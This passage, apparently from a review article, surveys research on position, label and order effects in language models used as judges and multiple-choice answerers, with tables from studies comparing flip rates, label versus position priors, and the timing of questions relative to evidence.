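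A swap test can't show whether the drift in *LUCID* is a position effect, because a late step depends on the ones before it and makes no sense at the start. A better test would put the same step once after a short correct derivation and once after a long one, and check whether its mark changes. Without such a test, the drift is only weak evidence for a position effect.

### Scale and reasoning on questions with a right answer

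The most optimistic results for newer models come from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, which concludes that larger models have less position bias and that thinking models are almost immune. The researchers put the correct option first for every question in MMLU, then second, third and fourth, and measured accuracy each time. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for models with thinking mode off. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. The last column averages results in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

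| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Other languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

The smallest model clearly does worst, but above that size, whether larger models do better depends on the prompt. When the models answered directly, the gap for Qwen3-235B was almost twice that for Qwen3-8B. Step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap for most models, and the larger ones then did somewhat better in English. But GPT-5.2's average gap outside English equals that of Qwen3-8B, largely because its gap is 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 6.0 or less in the other three languages. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since the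 questions are translations of one another.

The prompt can also create a bias. Adding five worked examples with direct answers widened the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper suggests that an uneven spread of correct answer letters among the examples may contribute.

In the study's other task, a model received 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and that document was put in five different places. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 for every other model. Most models still did best when the document was near the beginning or the end. Each position had 500 questions per language, so random variation could account for part of a gap of two or three points. It would tend to produce some gap even if position had no effect, because the best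 score can't be lower than the worst.

The claim about thinking models depends on two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less across positions in both tasks. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on multiple choice was already nearly even across positions when it reasoned step by step, so thinking had little left to improve, and it slightly lowered accuracy. GPT-5.2 was tested only without thinking.

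The researchers also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 used the documents better with thinking than without. Without thinking, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these cases and missed the most relevant document in 28%. The researchers found no clear reason for the rest. Thinking seems to have helped here partly by improving the search for evidence, which may matter less for a judge comparing two short answers.

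This measure also misses order effects that cancel out. Suppose that moving the correct option from first to last place turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy stays the same, although 20 results have changed. Similar accuracy at every position therefore rules out a strong overall preference for one position, but answers to individual questions may still depend on the order.

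### Reasoning models on hard comparisons

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, found large order effects in some of the strongest reasoning models. They turned experiments from 981 published machine-learning papers into written proposals, then had a language model produce a copy of each with one methodological flaw. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changes 2% of the text. The judge saw 1,858 pairs of original and flawed proposals, each in both orders, and had to pick the sounder design.

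The study reports two kinds of accuracy. Per-order accuracy counts each verdict separately, so guessing scores 50%. Both-orders accuracy gives credit only when the judge picks the original design both times, so guessing scores 25%. A judge that is right in only one order has changed its preferred text, which means that the two scores together give the flip rate:

flip rate = 2 × (per-order accuracy − both-orders accuracy)

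Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 66% of pairs correctly in a single order but only 43% correctly in both orders, so its verdict changed with the order on nearly half the pairs. The paper also counts the pairs that a model got right in only one order, and those counts are more exact.

| Model | Right in one order only | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 605 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% |
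| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 447 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 554 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 382 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 299 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 480 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 438 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% |

The GPT models improved with each version, while Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet both got worse from version 4.5 to 4.6. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, the newest models in the study, were the most accurate. They were right on 86% to 88% of pairs in each order and on 78% to 79% in both orders. That implies a flip rate of roughly 14% to 20%, so they were no more consistent than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its headline score uses Opus 5's answers for those.

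Flips account for many of the failures on this benchmark, where a model succeeds only if it picks the original design in both orders. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 together failed 1,704 times, and in 954 of those cases (56%) they picked the original in only one order.

The study sampled each order once, so some of the flips must be random variation. But random variation would not favour one slot, and Ebadian and colleagues report that when a model was right in only one of the two orders, it was often the order with the original design first. In those cases the model picked the first design both times. They have no clear explanation but suspect that material from the flawed design distorts how the model then assesses the original.

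They also checked whether these one-sided successes were lucky guesses by having another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compare the judge's reasoning in the order where it succeeded with a description of the planted flaw. Across 8,781 cases from 19 models, the reasoning identified the exact flaw and why it mattered 85.5% of the time, with 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning identified no flaw at all in only eight cases. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rechecked 160 of the classifications, GPT-5.2 agreed with most of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient.

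The audit shows that the judges could identify the flaw, but not that the flaw decided the verdict. The two designs differ in only one place, so a judge that favours whichever design comes first and then generates a reason will probably cite the planted flaw when the flawed design comes second. One of the paper's examples suggests that this can happen. A model criticised the flawed design for leaving certain failures out of a calculation when the original came first, but preferred the flawed design and praised the same omission when the original came second.

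Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length when the original design came second. This effect was clearest in the Claude Opus models, weaker in GPT-5.5, and slight in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence on every pair, so its confidence ratings were uninformative.

The simple model predicts this. If the original is better by d and the first slot adds b, its lead is d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. Both leads can be large enough to produce the right verdict, but the smaller one makes the decision closer. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning alone can't explain the drop in confidence, because for five models the reasoning was also longer on pairs where confidence stayed the same. That argument is suggestive at best, since the confidence scale had only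 three levels (high, medium and low) and a small drop would often leave the level unchanged.

Scoring each proposal on its own removes the order effect, but every model tested this way was less accurate than in pairwise judging, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate with this method, at 68.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least accuracy, as one would expect if order effects had lowered its pairwise score.

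### Can difficulty reconcile the results?

Thinking models seem almost unaffected by position in one study and quite sensitive to order in the other. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this, because DeepSeek-V4 appears in both studies. With thinking on, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely depended on the position of the correct option. When it judged pairs of research proposals, also with reasoning, it changed its verdict on 24% of pairs after their order was reversed.

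Difficulty is a plausible reason. MMLU is easy for current models, and Tamba's tests showed that easy questions can hide a position bias. The pairs in *Tampered ML* are hard to judge because the two proposals in each pair share 98% of their text.

Ebadian and colleagues also made the same pairs easier, which comes closer to a direct test. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro various kinds of help with 896 pairs that at least one of three top models had failed. Both models were right in both orders more often when they were told that one design contained a flaw, and more often still when they were told the type of flaw. This fits the idea that difficulty matters, but the models were now asked for the flawed design instead of the sounder one, so a habit of naming the first slot would count against whichever design came first. The share of pairs they judged correctly in both orders also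 rose, especially for Claude Opus 4.7, when the prompt kept the original question and included written reviews of both designs.

On 1,000 of the pairs, each model's both-orders accuracy also rose with the amount of reasoning it wrote before answering, with smaller gains at the high end. This result alone doesn't show that longer reasoning reduces order sensitivity, because both-orders accuracy can also rise when a model chooses the wrong answer in both orders less often.

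Part of the contrast comes from how the studies selected and scored their items. Before the main test, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders. This filter keeps the pairs on which those models flip, so it raises their flip rate and probably that of similar models. If Claude Opus 4.6 was in the group, its 47% overstates how often it would flip on an unfiltered set. Some of the remaining pairs may also have no clear answer. Based on a human review, the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, and the share was lowest among pairs that all three top models had failed. Many of the pairs that reviewers rejected contained a change they considered a legitimate alternative, so these pairs resemble ties.

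The difference in scoring can also make the effect look larger in *Tampered ML*, which counts every pair on which the choice changes. The multiple-choice study compares average accuracies, in which changes can cancel. But the order effects in *Tampered ML* often favoured the first slot, and a strong preference of that kind would affect average accuracy too. If the pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got right in only one order had all been right with the original first, its accuracy would have been about 90% in that order and 43% in the other.

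Difficulty also fails to explain the differences between models. The pairs should be harder for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Claude Opus 4.6, and the audit of their reasoning suggests that they were, yet Opus flipped far more often. The models must differ in b, or in how they weigh a flaw once they identify it. Haiku's results are also hard to explain by difficulty. It flipped on 30% of these demanding technical comparisons, where it had a thinking budget of 60,000 tokens, but on about 90% of the news summaries in *BayesJudge*.

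The summaries have no right answer. A judge can check a multiple-choice option against facts from its training, and can sometimes find a planted flaw by reasoning, but two adequate summaries of the same article may not differ in any way that settles which is better. A small quality gap, as assessed by the judge, therefore seems to predict order effects better than task difficulty does. To test this, researchers could run one model with thinking on and off, repeat each order several times, and use pairs whose quality gap they had measured separately.

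## Does the model prefer a position or a label?

In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research papers, a system answered 50 four-option questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. D was always the last option, so the system may have favoured either the letter D or the last position, and the data could not show which.

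An ordinary swap test has the same problem. It swaps the texts but not the labels, so the first text is always labelled A.

### Pulling the two apart

Suppose a model has to choose the best city for a film from a list of four, finds them equally suitable, and always picks the one at the top. The table shows what it would pick when the list changes, under each of two possible causes.

| List | If the model favours the letter A | If it favours first place |
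|---|---|---|
| A. Lisbon, B. Oslo, C. Prague, D. Vienna | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Texts reversed: A. Vienna, B. Prague, C. Oslo, D. Lisbon | Vienna | Vienna |
| Labels reversed: D. Lisbon, C. Oslo, B. Prague, A. Vienna | Vienna | Lisbon |
| Labels removed: Lisbon, Oslo, Prague, Vienna | no preference | Lisbon |
| Labels replaced: 1. Lisbon, 2. Oslo, 3. Prague, 4. Vienna | no preference, unless 1 works like A | Lisbon |

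Each control has a drawback. Reversing the labels makes the list look odd, which can lower accuracy. Removing the labels also changes the answer format, because the model has to respond in some other way, such as writing out the option. New labels in their usual order still mark the first option as the start of a series.

The simple model of the verdict between two answers, X and Y, can include the effects of both position and label. Its position term b becomes p + l, where p is the bias toward the first position and l is the bias toward the letter A.

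| Prompt | X's lead over Y |
|---|---|
| A: X, then B: Y | d + p + l |
| B: X, then A: Y (only the labels change) | d + p − l |
| B: Y, then A: X (only the order changes) | d − p + l |
| A: Y, then B: X (ordinary swap) | d − p − l |

An ordinary swap test compares the first and last rows, so it can only measure the sum of the position preference p and the label preference l. If p is 1 and l is −1, they cancel and the test shows no preference, although the model has both.

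### The label account

The best-known argument that models prefer a label comes from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). This group, which is not the one that tested GPT-4 on MT-Bench, gave 20 models questions from three benchmarks. On MMLU, LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when every correct answer was option A and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest when the correct answers were all C and lowest when they were all D.

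To measure the imbalance, they calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. They then either shuffled the letters, so that B could stand anywhere in the list, or removed them. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, in percentage points, were:

| Labels | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
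| Usual order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Removed | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the imbalance, whereas removing them almost eliminated it. If the model had preferred a position, shuffling would have spread that preference across all four letters and reduced the imbalance. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the main cause was that the model assigns a higher prior probability to certain letter tokens, whatever the options contain.

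Other models fitted this account less well. Without option letters, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced imbalance. For Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the imbalance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge grew slightly, which is what would happen if a letter preference had been offsetting a position preference. The paper acknowledges that position also matters, but calls its effect irregular.

Removing the letters also changed the answer format, which may explain some of the improvement. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write out its chosen option, and for the open models the researchers compared the likelihood of each option's text. *Look at the Text* (2024) questioned the practice of reading only the first token. *Bits or permutations?* reports its finding that when the first token and the written answer disagreed, the written answer was more robust to reordering.

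Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, also changed both things in their main comparison, putting an identical dash before every option and having 13 open models answer in full text. The variance in accuracy across placements of the correct answer fell by about two-thirds. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) added an intermediate condition that kept the letters but scored the text of the options. Order still affected the answers when the researchers removed the letters as well, and the Qwen and InternVL models showed the same pattern.

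### Estimating the prior

The correction that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues propose, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter times the model's belief in the text beside it. If each text appears once with each letter, the texts contribute equally to every letter's average log probability, which leaves

prior for a letter ∝ exp(average over orders of the log probability of that letter)

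For example, a model might compare two answers, X and Y. It gives option A a probability of 78% when A is X and 61% when A is Y, so it picks A both times. The formula gives a prior of about 70% for A and 30% for B. Dividing each option's probability by its prior and rescaling gives X about 60% in both orders, so the corrected choice is X both times.

PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies the average to the rest, which avoids running every question in several orders. But the first option is labelled A in every order, so the estimate also includes any preference for a position, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The correction's success is therefore not evidence that the bias comes from the label rather than the position.

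Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested a related correction on models that take images. The correction estimates the model's prior for each answer by averaging its predictions over many items, then divides by that prior. It raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points on two image-classification sets where every item had the same question and options. On more varied questions about images, the estimated prior for an answer correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with correctness, so dividing by it removed useful information.

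### Evidence that place matters in its own right

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a bank of 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, mainly to test how often models can find the correct answer with the question hidden. Hiding the question also removes most of the reasons to prefer one option, which makes position preferences easier to detect. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of items, Pixtral Large chose B on 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D on 42%.

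On 400 of the items, Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. An even spread would give each option 25%.

| Labels | Sonnet 4.6 chose first option | Sonnet 4.6 chose last option | Nova Pro chose first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% | 14.7% |
| Digits | 9.0% | 31.0% | 18.2% |

Ovcharov concludes that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second". Sonnet's avoidance of the first option supports this because it did not weaken when the token "A" was replaced, as an aversion to that token should have. Its preference for the last option depended much more on the labels and mostly disappeared when they were digits. However, the new labels kept their usual order, so a learned aversion to the first symbol of any series would also produce the avoidance of the first option.

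Ovcharov then put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignored the content, its accuracy for each position would equal how often it chose that position, and the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the correct answer came first to 65.0% when it came last, and the four added up to 143%, so it was using the content as well as favouring a position. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for a position, and its accuracies added up to 201%.

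Reversed numbering gives stronger evidence. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered lists of 5 to 160 candidates with one correct answer. On a medical diagnosis task with 160 candidates, three open models chose from the first fifth of the list 46% to 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly.

The researchers then gave the largest numbers to the earliest candidates. A preference for small numbers would now favour the end of the list, but the models still favoured the start, and did so more strongly in longer lists. This held for diagnosis, for questions that require combining facts, and for classifying scientific papers. The control avoids two weaknesses of the other tests, because the models still answer with a number and the first candidate no longer has the first label in the series.

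Lin and colleagues also inserted the correct answer at different points in a list containing a wrong candidate that the model already favoured. The later the correct answer came, the more often the model still chose the wrong one. They describe this as an early preference that becomes hard to overturn, though the result would be the same if later candidates counted for less. Attention did not predict the choices. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the candidates and Phi-4-mini gave more to later ones, yet both mostly chose early candidates.

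Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each model put the correct answer. When the option letters were removed, the share of correct answers in first place rose significantly in nine of the ten models, and the odds of first place rose by 76% overall. DeepSeek-Reasoner's share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, the exception, stayed at about 11%. If a letter prior had caused the preference for first place, removing the letters should have weakened it.

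The rise does not always mean a preference for first place. DeepSeek-Chat went from 17.0% to 22.9% and Gemini 3 Pro from 13.4% to 23.9%, so without letters they merely stopped avoiding first place. Writing options also differs from choosing among them. A model may write the true answer first because the false ones are variations on it, which would reveal little about how it weighs texts it is given.

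Tang and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations during the question, before any option existed. The probes predicted the position of the correct answer better than guessing, but they may have relied partly on the subject, since the usual position varied between subjects such as mathematics and history. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a vector to the activations near the end of the question moved the correct answer from A to B in up to 22.2% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for strong random vectors. The intervention sometimes also changed the question, so it did not isolate position.

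### Where each preference could act

A letter prior can add a constant to the output score of the token "A", whatever the texts contain. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a similar term in a judge that answers Yes or No: an uneven mix of example verdicts in the prompt shifts the score for Yes. Training can also change how often a model chooses each letter. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often when they later had ten options. A and B were also the first two options, so the models could have been favouring the positions rather than the letters.

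A constant of this kind cannot explain why a model still favours early candidates when their numbers are reversed. The model must now produce a different number for the first candidate, so it must have linked that number to the candidate's position. The constant also cannot explain a position preference when the candidates have no labels, because each answer then begins with its own words. Information about position must enter earlier, through the causal mask or the positional encoding, while the model processes the text. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) traces part of the position bias in LLM judges to a small set of attention heads.

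### From short options to long answers

The comparison most relevant to judging is in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). They changed only the labels or only the order of the answers in four sets of pairs, and measured how often the judge kept the same preference.

| Test set | Consistent when only labels change | Consistent when only order changes |
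|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% |

Order mattered more than labels on three of the four sets, by a wide margin on JudgeBench. Order also mattered more on the three multiple-choice sets, but by less than four points. The judge was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had already trained to resist ordinary swaps, so the table shows the effects that remained after that training. The balance between label and order effects might be different in an untrained judge.

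How researchers read a verdict can add a label effect. Villuri and colleagues found that taking the verdict from the first token overstated position bias in every condition they tested, because the forced choices usually went to the answer shown first. If that answer is always labelled A, a prior for "A" would produce the same result.

The position effects found by Ovcharov, Lin and Tang have not been tested on pairs of long answers. Ovcharov's options had a median length of 42 characters, Lin's longest candidates averaged about 116 tokens, and Tang's models wrote their own options. Removing the labels would also be awkward, because a judge needs some way to identify a 200-word answer without copying it out. Reversing the labels is easy. In Lin's study, a preference for early candidates remained after the reversal, but it grew with the number of candidates, so it may be much weaker with only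 two.

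## Does it matter when the model is asked to judge?

Dreben, Fiske and Hastie found that the timing of a judgement can decide whether people give more weight to early or late items. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, which predicts when primacy and recency effects will appear. If timing affected language models in the same way, moving the question could turn a primacy effect into a recency effect.

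### How people update

The model treats a belief as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person who answers after each item takes the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it. In a simple version, for evidence of strength e between 0 and 1:

evidence for: new belief = old belief + e × (1 − old belief)

evidence against: new belief = old belief − e × old belief

Each item therefore moves the belief a fixed fraction of the way to certainty, and a strong belief has further to fall than a weak one. Start from 0.5 and give both items a strength of 0.5:

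| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The later item has more influence in both orders, which is a recency effect. If the supporting item has strength a and the opposing item has strength b, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by a × b, whatever the starting belief.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final judgement. The rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each item, so an item that triples the odds and one that cuts them to a third cancel out in either order. In *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014) cite order effects as evidence that people do not revise their opinions by this rule.

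The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy when a person judges a short series of simple items only once, at the end. The early items set the anchor, and the person adjusts too little for the later ones. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025) that for complex material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even with a single final judgement, because people save effort by updating as they go.

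Fading attention can also produce primacy. If the second item in the example has a strength of only 0.2, "for, then against" ends at 0.6 and "against, then for" at 0.4, so the first item has more influence. Allahverdyan and Galstyan cite experiments that support this explanation, and others in which recency appeared once people gave both items equal attention. But one study that took care to keep attention steady still found primacy.

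To test the effect of timing, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence to read. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence came last. Those who judged only after each set of four showed no reliable order effect, although the model predicts recency for material this complex. In a second experiment, people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole, and again there was no detectable order effect. Recency seems to have depended on judging the late evidence one piece at a time.

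The people who judged every piece of evidence also rated its strength, and their updates roughly matched Bayes' rule applied to those ratings. They may therefore have combined the evidence well but rated the same piece as stronger when it came later.

### Asking a language model twice

The question can come before the evidence, after it, or at several points in a conversation. When the model answers at several points, each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

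Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, reported at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR that the timing of the question produced opposite biases in models and people. This difference appeared across many models, and newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

Another comparison, *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), found models and people much more alike. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified criminal cases from an earlier study of Polish judges, lawyers and lay people. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, presented in either order. The models rated guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or after each part, in 720 independent trials per model. The table gives the mean final ratings. The last column is the rating with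 the incriminating part last minus the rating with it first, so a positive number means recency.

| Who judged | Ratings given | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | one | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| | two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | one | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| | two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | one | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| | two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

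People and both models showed recency, and they showed more of it when they had given an earlier rating. A statistical test found no reliable difference between people and the two models in how much the earlier rating changed the order effect. The newer model also had the weaker order effect. Both findings conflict with those of Cekinmez and colleagues, but two models from one company are too few to overturn a result found across many models. The smaller differences in the table are approximate, because the cases varied widely in how guilty the defendant seemed and each cell had a slightly different mix of cases.

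The similarity between GPT-4o and people is partly superficial. In people, giving an earlier rating made the final one more extreme in the direction of the latest evidence, as expected if they were adjusting from an anchor. In GPT-4o, giving an earlier rating raised the final guilt rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating evidence came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating evidence came last. The first rating might have affected the final one simply as a number in the prompt. Researchers could test this by inserting a rating that the model had not given.

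Bessis and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the models to use legal expertise, think carefully or be ready to justify their ratings. Asking GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but overall the prompts had little consistent effect. The models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment did not test whether written reasoning would help.

An earlier question can also make a model's later answer more consistent with its other answers. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and one a nurse, and said that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models estimated the chance that this person was the doctor, and how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. When asked about surgery rates first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the chance at 100% in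 all 210 trials. When asked about them last, its median estimate was 95%. The models almost always said that nurses never perform surgery, which implies a chance of 100%. Question order also strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, and it affected people's answers less.

### The question before or after the text

The causal mask is a plausible reason for models and people to differ. A person can think back over the evidence with a new question in mind, but the mask prevents a model's vectors for the evidence from reflecting a later question.

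In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) found that models answered reading-comprehension questions less accurately when the question came before the passage. They tested 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on questions with four options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage before the question and options and 54.5% with the passage after them, even though the second order let the models use the question and options while processing the passage. This suggests that having to process the passage before seeing the question is not the main difficulty.

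Ok and Lee attribute the lower accuracy with the passage last to the model encoding every option before it has processed the evidence, which leaves it to match options to evidence at the end. They tested two rival explanations. If models had seen the passage-last format too rarely in training, the accuracy gap between formats should be larger for instruction-tuned models than for base models, but across nine matched pairs the two kinds of model had nearly the same gap. Adding five worked examples in the passage-last format also raised accuracy by only about 3 points. If models failed to retain the options, they should have repeated them less accurately with the passage last, but they repeated them at least as accurately as with the passage first.

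The researchers then changed what the options could draw on:

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, with the options cut off from the passage | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with option activations copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

The last two rows show that giving the options access to the passage helps. Copying the activations recovered about 40% of the gap, and repeating the options recovered about 56%, so encoding the options without access to the passage probably causes a good part of the loss, but not necessarily all of it. The cut-off test is harder to interpret because it pushed accuracy well below the passage-last score, which was almost the same as the score with no passage. Cutting the connections must have done some damage beyond hiding the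 evidence.

The gap was much smaller in models without a causal mask on their input, at 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 family and almost zero for BERT and its relatives. That fits the explanation, although these older models also differ in their training. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap halved to 7.5 points, which Ok and Lee count as further support. But accuracy was lower with reasoning in both arrangements, and the gap shrank because the passage-first score dropped more. The scores with and without reasoning also came from different scoring methods, so this result is weak evidence about whether reasoning recovers the lost accuracy.

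The loss from moving the passage to the end also depended on the position of the correct option. It was 22.4 points when the answer was A and 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that the loss is smaller for D because D is nearest to the passage. The same pattern would appear if models that could make little use of the passage tended to choose the last option, which would be an ordinary position bias.

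Results were similar for images. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) put a question before or after an image and found that four of five open models did worse with the question first. On NaturalBench, a set of grouped questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question correctly in 27.0% of groups with the question first and 35.1% with it last. Gemma-3-27B scored about the same either way.

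Putting the question first changed how Qwen3-VL encoded the picture, often towards concepts in the question. The difficulty came later, when the answer token had to use a question hundreds of image tokens back. In a separate test on 250 yes-or-no items, blocking the answer token's direct attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last and hardly changed it when the question came first. Blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the question first and had no effect with it last. However, the two arrangements had almost equal accuracy on those items without blocking, so the test shows what the answer depended on but doesn't explain the gap on the full benchmark. Repeating the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss, and on harder benchmarks a version that also repeated the image did better than either single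 arrangement.

Whether worked examples come before or after the query can also matter. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, gave ten open models the same five examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. The start of the system prompt usually gave the best results. The end of the user's message, the only position after the query, generally gave the worst and least stable results.

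The mask can explain why examples after the query help less, because the model encodes the query without them, but it can't explain the differences among the other three positions, where the model can use the examples when it encodes the query. There were also large exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, moving the examples from the start of the prompt to the end raised the share of improved predictions from 21.5% to 88% for Llama 3 70B but lowered it from 42% to 11% for Llama 3 3B. Cobbina and Zhou call the overall pattern a primacy bias, but it differs from favouring the first of two answers because the model isn't choosing between the examples.

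In Zheng and colleagues' default judging prompt, the user's question comes first, so the judge can use it when encoding both answers. A reference document placed after the answers would create the problem that Ok and Lee describe, but for both answers. In the simple model of the verdict, this could make the judge less sensitive to the quality difference d, so that an existing position preference b decides more pairs. It would not explain why b favours one slot. To test for an effect on b, researchers could put the judging criterion before, between or after the two answers and run a swap test on each version.

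### Evidence in a sequence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), models had to weigh up to 16 experimental results and state the probability of a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug raises a gene's activity in certain cancer cells. The study covers Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, the open model Qwen3-30B and three versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities.

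The test for order effects kept the evidence fixed and changed its position. Of the three trained versions of Qwen3, the one with the most accurate forecasts also had the largest primacy bias, at 1.01 decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so a bias of 1.01 multiplies them by about 1.26, enough to move a probability from 50% to 56%. Written reasoning reduced the primacy bias by about half a deciban, both before and after training.

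In the same trained version, order caused less inconsistency than the way the model combined evidence. When the model was given a supporting and an opposing result together, their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by 4.16 decibans, a factor of about 2.6 in the odds.

This version also overreacted, with updates about 2.4 times as large as the outcomes justified. In people, overreaction should produce recency, because each new item moves the belief too far, but here it occurred with primacy. The human account may not apply, because this version computes each probability afresh from everything in the prompt instead of adjusting a belief it stated earlier.

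Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared language models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical curve-fitting method whose final state cannot depend on the order of the data. The language models received points on an unknown curve, a few more at each step, and predicted its value elsewhere without written reasoning. The Gaussian process received the same points. When the order of the points changed, the language models' final predictions and confidence could change too.

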